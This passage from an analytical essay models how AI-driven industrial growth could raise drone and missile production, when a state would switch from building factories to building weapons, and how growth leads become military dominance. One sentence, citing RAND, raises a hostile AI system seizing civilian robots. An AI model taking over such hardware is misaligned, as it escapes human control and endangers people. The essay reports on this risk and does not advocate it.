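Denain and Rivière give the most detailed forecast of drone numbers. They ask how many drones factories could make if demand surged at the end of 2027. They apply the acceleration seen in past surges to current trends, which suggests an output of 150–600 million drones a year by the end of 2030. They also check the supply of parts and conclude that propellers, and possibly chips, would eventually limit production. Propeller production is much easier to scale up than production of the reducers that humanoid robots need.

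| Drones per year by the end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's judgement | Average yearly growth from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 100–200 million | Achievable | 44–66% |
| 300–500 million | Ambitious but physically plausible | 80–99% |
| 1 billion | Hard | 129% |

The growth rates in the last column are calculated from the 2025 figure of 16 million. If drone production instead grew at 20 or 30 percent a year, it would reach only 40 or 59 million by 2030. Even the cautious forecast is well above that, although it assumes that people still run the factories.

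The forecast includes civilian drones, so it is not an estimate of military production. It is also a forecast of yearly output. The study's other figure, about 312 million drones in 2031 on current trends, appears to be a total stock, since production that kept doubling every 33 months, as it has recently, would reach only about 73 million a year by then.

To estimate how much a surge in demand can speed up production, Denain and Rivière looked mainly at wartime cases:

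| Product | Yearly growth before the surge | Yearly growth during the surge |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 25% | 180% |
| US tanks, Second World War | 157% | 347% |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 32% | 91% |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 0% | 70% |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 11% | 32% |

These figures suggest that projections could be far too low for a country that is rearming if they assume weapons output grows only as fast as the economy. US and European shell production grew 70 percent a year while their economies grew slowly. At that rate, output rises nearly fivefold in three years. With a constant military share, an economy growing 30 percent a year would take six years to increase military output that much.

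Rearmament can be fast because governments start from a low level of weapons production and redirect existing factories. Weapons output grows more slowly once those factories are busy, and wartime production fell sharply as soon as demand disappeared. Explosive economic growth matters more over longer periods because it keeps adding factories that governments can redirect.

The cases also vary too much to give a reliable rule. Denain and Rivière assume that a surge multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. For first-person-view drones, the closest match to the product they are forecasting, the multiplier was only 1.2. But makers of these drones started in small workshops and reached a combined output of more than 2 million drones a year, which suggests that drone production can grow before large new factories are built.

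### Industrial projections without weapon counts

Binder models industrial growth in the most detail but makes the most general claim about weapons. He claims that an automated economy would outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, and argues that even a state with few people could then field far more firepower than a much more populous state without automated industry. He adds that many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base.

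His argument about population is sound if machines can replace both arms workers and soldiers, but the state would still have to build that industrial base. If its industry started at a twentieth of its rival's size, it would have to double every year for more than four years to catch up, even if the rival's did not grow. The government would also have to choose weapons over other goods. Binder points out that the machines could just as easily build houses and hospitals, so he treats the military share of output as a political decision.

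In AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, US companies hold 70 percent of the world's computing power in the late summer of 2027 and China holds 10 percent. China's AI systems speed up its research tenfold, compared with 25-fold in the United States. Chinese leaders conclude that small differences in AI today will become critical gaps in military capability, and the White House asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres. In the version where the race continues, superintelligence arrives that December. The US government then uses it to industrialise rapidly and manufacture robots, partly in special economic zones, alongside an arms race.

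The scenario's military gap begins as a gap in computing and research. Missiles still have to be built, so seven times as much computing power does not by itself provide seven times as many of them. China's larger manufacturing sector could offset some of the American lead in AI during the first few years. The offset would shrink if AI improved weapons quickly enough for quality to matter more than numbers, or if the United States automated its factories sooner.

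RAND has examined the related risk that AGI could control large numbers of mobile, dexterous robots. Its researchers expect the benefits of advanced robots to outweigh the risks in many contexts, but they found no straightforward way to regulate dangerous combinations of capabilities. The risk also makes military robots harder to count, because an army or a hostile AI system could take over robots that companies bought for civilian work.

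The table compares the projections. The growth assumptions differ so much that the results should not be averaged or treated as a range.

| Source | Date | Growth assumption | What it counts | Conversion assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | 2023 | Robots double in less than a year, later in months | Human-size robots | Car plants make the same weight of robots | 1 billion a year, or 10 billion at ten times the scale |
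| 80,000 Hours | 2024 | The economy doubles every few months | Small drones and interceptors | Equipment grows with energy and materials | 100 billion drones and thousands of interceptors per missile, as illustrations |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 2025 | A century of technological progress in a few years | Nuclear warheads | Warheads grow with the economy | A thousand times more |
| AI 2027 | 2025 | Superintelligence in December 2027, then rapid industrialisation | Computing power and research speed | A lead in AI becomes a military lead | An arms race between the US and China |
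| Denain and Rivière | 2026 | Demand surges at the end of 2027 | Drones of all kinds | Military and civilian drones not separated | 100–200 million a year achievable by the end of 2030 |
| Binder | 2026 | Output doubles about once a year | Industrial output | More industry means more of every weapon | More weapons than any rival, with no number given |

### How quickly armed forces could use the output

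Critics of projecting weapons output from industrial growth argue that armed forces adopt technology more slowly than firms develop it. Unlike a company, which can start using a new machine when it arrives, an army also has to test it, train people to work with it, and change its tactics and supply system.

When the economy grows quickly, delays in procurement leave an army further behind what industry can make. Suppose an army takes five years to bring a new weapon into service and buys only what industry could make when it placed the order. At 3 percent annual growth, the economy at the time of the order was about 14 percent smaller than when the weapons enter service. At 30 percent growth it was about a quarter of its later size, and with yearly doubling it was a thirty-second.

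Slow adoption is a bigger problem for Shulman's drone swarms than for Binder's shells. An army that already fires artillery shells can use more of them without new tactics, although it needs enough guns, trucks and depots. A force of autonomous, insect-sized drones would require new rules about who may order an attack and new ways of telling friend from enemy. The war in Ukraine shows that armies at war can adopt a new weapon quickly, but a peacetime ministry is under less pressure to do so.

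Shulman answers a similar objection, that regulation would slow the build-up, by arguing that military competition would overcome the resistance. Countries could restrict nuclear power or genetically modified crops without becoming militarily helpless. But the major powers all either built nuclear weapons or relied on allies that had them, because nothing else gave them comparable protection. He also expects AI lawyers and officials to help governments process paperwork, which could speed up procurement and the approval of new factories.

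He thinks growth could slow significantly if the great powers could agree on ways to limit the fear of a rival's sudden advantage, and he suggests that even enthusiasts might accept a doubling every year instead of every month. But he doubts that states would restrict growth drastically, since an agreement would have to include all the great powers.

The nuclear comparison is good evidence that governments would want the new weapons, but weaker evidence that they could adopt them quickly, because an army can take years to learn to use even a weapon it urgently wants.

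Binder argues that a few years' delay in adoption is negligible next to the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. He is writing about the economy as a whole, and he is probably right about the date of the growth explosion. A few years matter much more in a comparison between two armed forces. If both take equally long to adopt new weapons, neither gains. But if industry doubles every year and the leading state's army takes two years longer than its rival's, the delay cancels out a two-year lead in industry.

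## Working out arsenals from economic growth

The United States publishes what it spends on weapons and what many of them cost, and some manufacturers announce how many they deliver. A forecaster can use these figures in the five-factor chain to estimate an arsenal from a growth rate. The illustrative projection here assumes a US-sized economy growing 3, 20 or 30 percent a year. It applies each rate from the first day, although an automated economy would probably take several years to reach the faster rates.

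### The starting figures

Money for buying weapons comes from the procurement budget. The Department of Defense (2026) defines procurement as spending on finished items for use or storage, including their initial spare parts. This budget pays for trucks and radios as well as missiles, but not for research, wages or fuel.

The department, which now also uses the name Department of War, spent \$186.5 billion on procurement in fiscal year 2025. The Department of War's *Procurement Programs (P-1)* (2026) gives \$223.8 billion for 2026 and a request of \$413.1 billion for 2027. The projection starts from the 2026 figure because Congress had not passed a 2027 defence budget when the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) came out in September. More than a third of the request also depends on a separate bill outside the yearly defence appropriations. Starting from the request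 would make every later figure 85 percent larger, equivalent to two years and four months of growth at 30 percent a year.

Even the 2026 figure is unusual, because \$55.6 billion of it comes from a one-off law that Congress passed in 2025. The figure is 20 percent above the 2025 total, but without that money procurement would have fallen by about a tenth.

The expensive weapon in this projection is the PAC-3 MSE, an interceptor that Patriot air-defence batteries fire at incoming missiles and aircraft. The Army's 2026 budget buys 357 of them for \$1.77 billion, or \$5.0 million each. Lockheed Martin (2025) announced a separate Army order of 1,970 interceptors and related hardware for \$9.8 billion, about the same price per interceptor. The company delivered 620 in 2025 (Lockheed Martin, 2026), some of them presumably to other countries.

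The cheap weapon is a small drone that flies into its target. The Pentagon is buying them through a series of competitions called the Drone Dominance Program. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* sets out the original plan to buy 30,000 drones at \$5,000 each in the first round and 150,000 at \$2,300 each by the last. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that the first round led to orders for about 30,000 and that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 more after the second.

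| | PAC-3 MSE interceptor | Small attack drone |
|---|---|---|
| Price | \$5.0 million | \$5,000 |
| Starting yearly output | 620 (delivered in 2025) | 90,000 (ordered or planned in 2026) |
| Cost of that output | \$3.1 billion | \$450 million |

The drone figure is the weaker of the two because it is based on orders, not deliveries. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, reports that the winning companies fell behind because they could not get enough parts. Money was clearly not the obstacle, since the whole first order was worth \$150 million at the planned price, less than a thousandth of the procurement budget.

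For the same reason, it is safer to start from what factories make now and let that grow than to divide the budget by the price. At \$5 million each, \$223.8 billion would pay for about 45,000 interceptors, 72 times as many as Lockheed Martin delivered in 2025. But the budget also has to buy submarines, aircraft and everything else, and no existing factory could make the other 44,000 missiles.

### Output and totals over five years

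Suppose first that the military share stays constant, along with the other terms in the chain after national output. Weapons production then grows at the same rate g as the economy. If production in the base year is F, the flow in year t and the total bought from year 1 to year t are

flow = F × (1 + g)^t

total = F × (1 + g) × ((1 + g)^t − 1) / g

| Growth per year | Flow in year five (base year = 1) | Total over five years (in base years' output) | Interceptors in year five | Interceptors over five years | Drones in year five | Drones over five years |
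|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.16 | 5.5 | 720 | 3,390 | 104,000 | 492,000 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 8.9 | 1,540 | 5,540 | 224,000 | 804,000 |
| 30% | 3.7 | 11.8 | 2,300 | 7,290 | 334,000 | 1,060,000 |

By the fifth year, the economy growing 30 percent a year makes 3.2 times as many weapons as the one growing 3 percent. Over the whole five years, it makes only 2.1 times as many, because the total includes the early years, when the two economies are close in size. In the first year, the faster-growing one makes only 26 percent more.

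A slow start widens this difference between annual production and the accumulated total. In the earlier illustration of a small automated sector inside a large economy, output is 2.4 times larger after five years, with most of the rise in the last two. With a constant military share, weapons purchases over the five years would total 7.7 times the base year's purchases, compared with 8.6 times if output grew steadily to the same final level.

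Current plans for these two weapons already call for growth as fast as that in the table's faster rows. Lockheed Martin's output of interceptors rose by more than 60 percent over the two years to 2025, or more than 26 percent a year. In January 2026 the company announced a seven-year agreement to raise capacity to about 2,000. Going from 620 to 2,000 over seven years requires growth of 18 percent a year. The drone programme, which started in 2025, is growing faster still and aims for more than 200,000 drones in total by 2027.

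Such growth is possible in a slow economy because both weapons take up a tiny part of the budget. The 620 interceptors cost the equivalent of about 1.4 percent of all US procurement in 2026. A government can triple a programme of that size by spending a little less on other things, but it cannot triple every programme that way. Economic growth of 20 or 30 percent would let it expand all of them at once.

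The table also holds prices constant, which probably makes the drone figures too low. Under its plan, the Army would buy five times as many drones in the last round as in the first for only 2.3 times the money. Interceptor prices fall less. The 2027 request is for an order nearly eight times larger than in 2026, and it works out at \$4.4 million per missile, 12 percent below the 2026 price.

### From yearly output to an arsenal

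Purchases add to a stock of weapons that already exists, and every year some of that stock wears out, becomes obsolete or gets used. If S is the stock at the end of a year, d is the fraction retired each year and F is the year's production, then

S(this year) = (1 − d) × S(last year) + F(this year)

Army Recognition's *US Army multiplies PAC-3 MSE missile production by four* reports that the US Army had received 2,047 PAC-3 MSE interceptors by the end of fiscal 2023. Adding 230 for 2024 and 214 for 2025 gives about 2,500. This is an upper limit on the current stock, because it includes any the Army has since fired or given away.

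The next table starts from a stock of 2,500 interceptors and assumes that the Army's annual purchases, 357 in 2026, grow with the economy. It also assumes that interceptors arrive in the year the Army buys them, that nobody fires any, and that the Army retires 5 percent of its stock each year. The 5 percent is not a published figure.

| Growth per year | Bought in year five | Stock after five years | Stock after ten years | Part of the ten-year stock built in the last five years |
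|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 410 | 3,710 | 4,920 | 42% |
| 20% | 890 | 4,870 | 11,080 | 66% |
| 30% | 1,330 | 5,830 | 18,980 | 76% |

After five years, the army in the 30 percent economy buys 3.2 times as many interceptors a year as the army in the 3 percent economy, but its stock is only 1.6 times as large because both stocks still include the missiles the armies owned at the start. After ten years, it buys ten times as many a year and its stock is 3.9 times as large. Someone who compared only production figures would expect the faster-growing state to dominate several years before its arsenal was large enough.

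A fast-growing arsenal is mostly new because each year's production is much larger than any earlier year's. If production grows at a steady annual rate g and a fraction d of the stock is retired each year, the stock eventually settles at (1 + g)/(g + d) years' worth of current production. With 5 percent retired each year, that is 12.9 years' worth at 3 percent growth and 3.7 at 30 percent.

Retirements therefore matter much less when growth is fast. Doubling the retirement rate to 10 percent would eventually leave the slow economy's arsenal 38 percent smaller, but the fast economy's only 12.5 percent smaller. A lack of good data on how long missiles last is thus less of a problem for forecasts at 30 percent growth than at 3 percent.

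New weapons may also be better. In the first drone competition, Harper reports, only 24 percent of the drones managed to fly 10 kilometres. A few months later, all 11 designs that the Pentagon tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres. These are the programme's own results, and the companies had months to prepare for the test. Still, a state that bought most of its drones in the past year would have a clear advantage over one with the same number of older drones. But it would have had less time to train crews and find faults, and a single design flaw could affect most of its arsenal.

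Whether flow or stock matters more depends on how quickly a war uses up weapons. Armies fight a short war with the stock on hand. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* concludes that US operations in 2026 exposed "the insufficient depth of U.S. munitions stocks". In a long war, losses replace retirements in the equation and can be very large. An army that used up half its drones every month could never hold more than about six weeks' production at a steady rate of supply. Its strength would depend almost entirely on current output, so the faster economy would have close to its full 3.2-fold advantage in the fifth year.

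### Raising the military share

The calculations so far assume that military spending stays a constant share of a growing economy, but that share could also rise. The Senate committee puts its proposed 2027 defence budget of \$1.07 trillion at 3.22 percent of GDP, which implies a GDP of about \$33 trillion. It contrasts this with the president's call for NATO allies to spend 5 percent. Going from 3.22 to 5 percent would multiply US military spending by 1.6, as much as 20 months of economic growth at 30 percent a year.

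Military spending takes a far larger share of GDP in wartime. A commonly quoted round figure for the US peak in the Second World War is 40 percent. The exact number depends on what counts as military spending, but it makes little difference here, because a rise from 3 to 40 percent multiplies spending 13-fold and a rise to 35 percent would multiply it 12-fold. If the share stayed at 3 percent, a 13-fold increase would take ten years of economic growth at 30 percent a year, 14 years at 20 percent, or 88 years at 3 percent.

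A slow-growing economy on a war footing could therefore have a higher military output than a much faster-growing one at peace. Take two economies of equal size, one growing 3 percent a year and spending 40 percent of its output on the military, the other growing 30 percent a year and spending 3 percent. The mobilised economy spends more on its military each year for the first 11 years, and its cumulative military spending stays ahead for nearly 16 years. This comparison overstates its advantage somewhat because it assumes that the economy mobilises instantly.

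But a state can make a large increase in its military share only once. The share cannot exceed 100 percent, so a country that has already reached 40 percent could at most increase its spending another 2.5-fold, even if its people consumed nothing and it built no factories. An economy growing at 30 percent a year matches that increase in three and a half years and then keeps growing. Once a state has mobilised, its weapons output grows only as fast as its economy. The fast-growing state can also mobilise later. If it raised its military share from 3 to 40 percent after five years of growth at 30 percent, its military spending would be about 50 times what it was at the start.

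The share of military spending that goes to equipment has a similar limit. Procurement is about 22 percent of the Pentagon's \$1.01 trillion budget for 2026, so spending the entire budget on equipment would raise procurement only about 4.5-fold. Replacing soldiers with machines would allow some of that increase.

The 2027 request would raise both shares. Total Pentagon funding would rise by 44 percent to \$1.45 trillion, or roughly 4.4 percent of GDP, and procurement would rise from 22 to 28 percent of that total. Multiplying the two increases (1.44 × 1.28) gives the 85 percent rise in procurement, which requires the economy to grow by only a few percent.

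It is less certain how much of that money will turn into weapons. The request includes 2,798 interceptors for the Army, more than Lockheed Martin could make in a year even after its seven-year expansion. All but 244 depend on the separate bill. Growing from 244 to 2,798 at 30 percent a year would take about nine years, but here the difference depends on whether Congress passes that bill. The Congressional Research Service found that nearly all the money for the drone programme depends on the same bill. Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ \$1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts \$69 Billion From Reconciliation Request* describes an attempt to reduce that risk by moving some requested items, including multi-year purchases of munitions, into the regular budget.

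Manufacturers also need to believe that a higher military share will last before they expand production. The Senate committee argues that one-time funding will not expand munitions production, and Lockheed Martin's agreement promises long-term demand so that the company can risk investing in new plant. If a government doubled its military budget for only one year, the extra money might mostly lead to higher prices and longer queues rather than more weapons.

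A larger military share also slows growth unless the extra spending comes out of household consumption. In a simplified case, an automated economy has no household consumption and would double every year if it reinvested all its output. If it gives 3 percent of its output to the military, it still doubles in little more than a year. If it gives 40 percent, it doubles every 20 months. The 40 percent policy initially produces 13 times as many weapons per year, but less than four times as many after five years, and after about ten years the 3 percent policy produces more. The choice between them depends on when the state expects to need its arsenal.

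### Factories first or weapons first

Binder expects that countries with automated economies would reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another. He does not say when they would switch from reinvesting to building weapons. A simple model gives the best time to switch for a state that wants the largest possible arsenal on a known date.

Let Y be the economy's yearly output and W its stock of weapons. The state puts a share u of its output into weapons and the rest into new factories, and r is the continuous rate at which output grows if everything goes into factories. There is no consumption, nothing wears out, and any factory can make either product:

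dY/dt = r(1 − u)Y

dW/dt = uY

A state with a dollar of output τ years before the deadline can turn it into a dollar's worth of weapons now, or into factories that will make r dollars' worth of weapons a year until the deadline, or rτ in total. Factories are the better choice as long as rτ is greater than 1, that is, until 1/r years before the deadline. The best plan is therefore to build only factories until that moment and only weapons from then on. This is the same pattern as in the turnpike theorem, with arms as the final product.

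Calculus gives the same result. If output starts at Y₀ and the state switches to weapons after s years, its arsenal at the deadline T is

W = Y₀ × e^(rs) × (T − s)

W is largest when T − s = 1/r, which gives W = (Y₀/r) × e^(rT − 1). If the state instead splits its output evenly between factories and weapons throughout, it ends with W = (Y₀/r) × (e^(rT/2) − 1).

The table applies these formulas to a deadline five years away. Arsenals are in years' worth of the economy's starting output.

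| Fastest possible growth per year | 1/r (years) | Best time to switch to weapons | Arsenal with the best plan | Even split | Only weapons from the first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.5 | At once | 5.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 30% | 3.8 | After 1.2 years | 5.2 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 100% | 1.4 | After 3.6 years | 17.0 | 6.7 | 5.0 |

If the economy doubles every year, the best plan yields 2.5 times the arsenal of an even split between factories and weapons, and 3.4 times that of making only weapons. No other fixed split does noticeably better than an even one. The best plan produces more because it builds factories before weapons, and factories built in the first year have time to multiply.

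An economy that can grow at most 20 percent a year should start making weapons immediately if it has only five years. At 30 percent, building factories first yields at most 4 percent more weapons over the same period. The benefit is larger over ten years, and at 30 percent the state would build factories for a little over six years and end up with 1.9 times as many weapons as if it had made only weapons from the start. These rows apply only if 20 or 30 percent is the fastest the economy can grow, not the rate left after high consumption.

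### Why a state would start arming earlier

Under the best plan, the state builds no new weapons for more than three and a half of its five years. If the attack came after three years, the state would have only its original arsenal, while a state that split its output evenly would have added weapons worth 2.6 years of starting output. The state that waited would not catch up until about 13 months before the deadline.

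Arming early leaves the state with a smaller arsenal if the attack comes on the expected date. With yearly doubling, for every weapon it builds on the first day, the state gives up nearly 12 that it could have had at the deadline. But it can insure against an earlier attack with a smaller sacrifice. Suppose it puts a tenth of its output into weapons from the beginning and makes the full switch at the same time as before. Its final arsenal is 14 percent smaller than under the best plan, but after three years it already has weapons worth almost 11 months of starting output. Most states would probably accept that exchange. A tenth of output is also a large share by present standards, since US procurement takes less than 1 percent of GDP.

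The model also assumes that factories can switch to weapons instantly. If they produce nothing during the changeover, the state has to start switching earlier, and in an economy that doubles yearly, each year of changeover halves its final arsenal. A changeover of more than 16 months would make the best plan worse than an even split, assuming the even split's arms plants are already running and need no changeover.

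Whether real factories could meet that limit depends on the weapon. Denain and Rivière estimated that converting a US car plant to make robots would take six to ten months, which would be fast enough. Lockheed Martin's agreement to roughly triple interceptor capacity runs for seven years, though human builders and a peacetime budget set that pace. Drones are simpler, but a parts shortage still delayed an order of only 30,000. A state could shorten the changeover by keeping a small production line open for every weapon it might need and stockpiling the parts that take longest to make. Its army would still have to absorb nearly the whole arsenal in the last 17 months.

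Switching the whole economy to arms would also show rivals that a country expected a war within a year and a half, and they might attack before the new weapons were ready. They would have an even better opportunity during the years of factory building, when the country had the most to lose and few new weapons to defend it with. The plan therefore suits an attacker better than a defender, because an attacker can plan the buildup around the date it chooses for the war, while a defender has to be ready every year.

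## Calculating how a lead grows

How far one state pulls ahead of another depends on how the second grows after the first begins to grow fast. The second may soon match the first's growth rate, stay slow for years, or accelerate along its own path from a smaller base. A two-year head start can therefore lead to a modest gap or an enormous one, and writers who predict military dominance often don't say which of these cases they assume.

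### A head start at equal growth rates

Suppose two economies are the same size and one starts growing fast h years before the other. Once both are growing, each doubles every T years. The leader has completed h/T doublings by the time the rival starts, so

output ratio = 2^(h/T)

After that both economies grow by the same percentage each year, and the ratio stays where it is.

| Head start | 20% growth | 30% growth | Doubling every year | Doubling every six months |
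|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| One year | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| Two years | 1.4 | 1.7 | 4 | 16 |
| Five years | 2.5 | 3.7 | 32 | 1,024 |

At 20 or 30 percent growth, a rival could cancel a two-year head start by devoting a larger share of its output to arms. If output doubles every year, as Binder estimates, the leader has four times the rival's output. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the doubling time at four to eight months once manufacturers change their methods, which would give the leader 8 to 64 times the rival's output. Because the doubling time is in the exponent, a twofold uncertainty about it leaves the final ratio very uncertain.

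The gap in output can widen even if the ratio stays constant. Suppose the leader makes 4,000 missiles a year and the rival makes 1,000. If both double their output three times, they will make 32,000 and 8,000 a year, and the gap will have grown from 3,000 missiles a year to 24,000.

The formula assumes that the rival's economy does not grow before its own takeoff. If it grows 3 percent a year instead, a two-year head start makes the leader 1.6 times as large rather than 1.7 at 30 percent growth, and 3.8 times rather than 4 with yearly doubling. The assumption that both economies reach their full growth rate immediately matters more. In the earlier illustration of a small automated sector inside a large economy, growth took several years to pick up. If two such economies start two years apart, the leader is only 1.17 times as large when the rival begins. The ratio is 1.5 after four years,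 2.1 after six and 3.1 after ten, and it eventually settles at 3.3. A rival that started late would therefore face an opponent not much stronger than itself for the first few years.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder argues that industrial economies should have similar maximum growth rates because they use broadly similar manufacturing processes. Their sizes differ much more. If two economies grow at the same rate, a head start multiplies the initial ratio of their sizes by the factor the early starter grows in that time. A state with a third of its rival's industry therefore needs a head start of about six years to match it at 20 percent annual growth, 4.2 years at 30 percent, or 19 months if industry doubles every year.

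### A lasting difference in growth rates

If the rival never speeds up, the lead keeps growing. When the leader grows at a yearly rate g and the rival at a lower rate r, the ratio after t years is

output ratio = starting ratio × ((1 + g) / (1 + r))^t

In the table, the rival economy grows 3 percent a year. The two middle columns are for economies that start at equal size, and the last two show how long the faster economy takes to catch up if it starts out smaller.

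| Leader's growth per year | Ratio after five years | Ratio after ten years | Years to make up a threefold deficit | Years to make up a tenfold deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.1 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 15.1 |
| 30% | 3.2 | 10.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| 100% | 28 | 762 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

These ratios are far larger than those from a head start because the rival goes ten years without automating. If the rival began growing at 30 percent after three years, the leader's advantage would level off at 2.0 instead of reaching 10.3.

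Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach tens of percent a year and that the leaders' GDP would "trounce" everyone else's within a decade at most. He appears to mean a lasting difference. He is right if the others keep growing slowly for most of that decade. If a rival of equal size starts the same growth two years later, a leader growing 30 percent a year ends up only about 1.6 times as large as the rival.

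A major power would need a strong reason to stay at 3 percent growth while its rival grew ten times as fast. It might lack the AI systems, lose access to parts it cannot make, or restrict automation at home, though according to the description of Moorhouse's interview with Binder, competition would make such restraint unstable. A smaller difference could last longer. If two economies of equal size grew at 30 and 20 percent a year, the first would be 2.2 times as large as the second after ten years.

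### Overtaking by saving more

Savings are one possible source of a lasting difference, and they could favour the state that reached AGI second. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that authoritarian countries might expand their industry faster because they can hold down consumption and reinvest more, or because they are readier to ignore environmental rules. Power could then shift away from democracies, perhaps decisively. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the same possibility in a podcast for Forethought, where they ask whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance. Phil Trammell also takes up the question of autocracies outgrowing democracies in Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*

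In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, automated factories could double in number every two years if all of them made more factories, but only three-quarters do, and the rest make other goods. The stock therefore grows 1.75-fold every two years. After ten years it is 16 times its starting size, while a country that used every factory to make more factories would have 32 times as many as it began with.

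Whether saving more can overcome a head start depends on a simple ratio. Suppose two economies of equal size have the same maximum growth rate. The leader reinvests a share a of its output, the follower reinvests a larger share b, and the follower starts h years late. If growth is proportional to the share reinvested, the follower draws level t years after it starts, where

t = h × a / (b − a)

The maximum growth rate cancels out of the formula, so it doesn't affect how long the follower takes to catch up. Faster growth gives the leader a bigger lead, but it also lets the follower close the gap proportionally faster. If the leader reinvests half its output and has a two-year head start, a follower that reinvests 60 percent catches up in ten years, one that reinvests 70 percent in five, and one that reinvests 90 percent in two and a half.

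The leader is stronger than the follower throughout that time. At a maximum continuous growth rate of 0.8 per year, it is 2.2 times as large as the follower when the follower starts. The leader could use that period to arm, seek an agreement on favourable terms, or raise its savings.

The last option is the main weakness of the argument. A democracy that could see a rival about to overtake it would have good reason to consume less, and the United States gave up a great deal of civilian output in the Second World War. An authoritarian government can also spend what it withholds from its people on palaces or artillery shells instead of investing it. During the transition period, saving more than about 70 percent of output brings no further gain. The argument is therefore more convincing for the second half of a ten-year projection than for the first.

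### Growth that speeds up with size

In both calculations so far, an economy's growth rate does not depend on its size. Davidson, in his 2025 essay for Forethought, considers what happens if it does. He represents this superexponential growth with a hyperbolic equation, in which the growth rate is proportional to output:

dY/dt = kY²

The solution is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the economy's starting output and k is the same constant for every country. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

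For example, if the leader starts at twice the rival's size and initially grows at a continuous rate of 30 percent a year, the rival initially grows at 15 percent a year.

| Years | Leader's output | Rival's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 1.8 | 11.0 |

If both economies had grown at the same constant rate, the ratio would still be 2. Most of the increase comes in the third year, when the leader's output quadruples. By the end of that year, output is doubling every 2.8 months, which is faster than Binder's range for an economy that has already changed its production methods. Four months later, the equation gives infinite output. The ratio of 11 after three years therefore comes from the part of the curve where the equation is least believable.

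Under hyperbolic growth, the rival follows the same path as the leader, three years and four months behind, and this lag stays constant however large the ratio between them becomes. If each economy stops accelerating once it doubles yearly, the ratio settles at 2^(3.33/1), or about 10. If each stops at a doubling every six months, it settles at about 100. The initial difference in size therefore becomes a head start, and the final ratio depends on the length of that head start and the shortest doubling time an economy can reach.

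### Could one country outgrow the world?

Davidson uses this model to judge whether growth alone could bring a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, one that starts eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large. Under superexponential growth without trade or copying, the largest economy eventually produces more than 99 percent of world output. Davidson thinks output would have to double at least every couple of years for this to happen, and considers doublings within weeks plausible at the limits of technology. He leaves aside whether other countries would go to war to prevent it.

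Countries that trade with one another share the benefits of each other's growth, so the relevant economy is the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries would outgrow it if they all traded among themselves. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

He thinks the United States could get there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the US share to about 70 percent. He presumably means that US output would rise eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, which gives 73 percent, since a 25 percent share can't itself rise eightfold. Reaching half requires a threefold relative gain. By the formula for a lasting difference in growth rates, that takes 4.7 years at 30 percent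 growth or 7.2 years at 20 percent, if the rest of the world grows at 3 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

However, a bare majority would not bring dominance quickly. In Davidson's equation, a bloc with 51 percent of output that starts out growing at a continuous rate of 30 percent a year is only seven weeks ahead of the other 49 percent. If growth levelled off with output doubling every year, the leading bloc would end up about 10 percent larger than its rival. Both economies would need to reach a doubling time of about a week for a seven-week lead to become 99 percent of world output. A bloc with 60 percent starts 20 months ahead and would end up with about 76 percent if output doubled yearly. The size of the initial majority therefore matters a great deal unless industry can grow extraordinarily fast.

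**Dependence on foreign suppliers.** No country makes everything its industry needs. American chip production, for example, depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what that company knows before it could replace them. Davidson replies that a leader with more than half of world output could withstand a break with its suppliers. In his example, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third, which leaves the leader's share unchanged. Because the leader could survive this outcome, it could negotiate a trade deal that avoids the loss while preserving its ability to pull ahead. It could also separate from its suppliers gradually, so that its output never falls.

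He adds that a few weeks of slower growth might seem a small sacrifice for economic dominance. The delay would be that short only near the end of an industrial explosion. Recovering from a threefold fall takes 1.6 doublings, which is 19 months if output doubles every year, 4.2 years at 30 percent growth and six years at 20 percent. He also assumes that both sides lose the same share of their output. If the leader began with 60 percent of world output and lost two thirds of it while the others lost only half of theirs, the two sides would end up the same size.

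Suppose 100 people each control an equal part of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, they set a precedent, and 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the bloc. Davidson gives four reasons why they might join anyway. They might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make binding promises not to split again. A shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and if the bloc is a single country, its government can stop any part from breaking away. He finds the last two reasons the most compelling. They apply well to a country or a close alliance, but less well to a bloc whose members joined only to be on the winning side.

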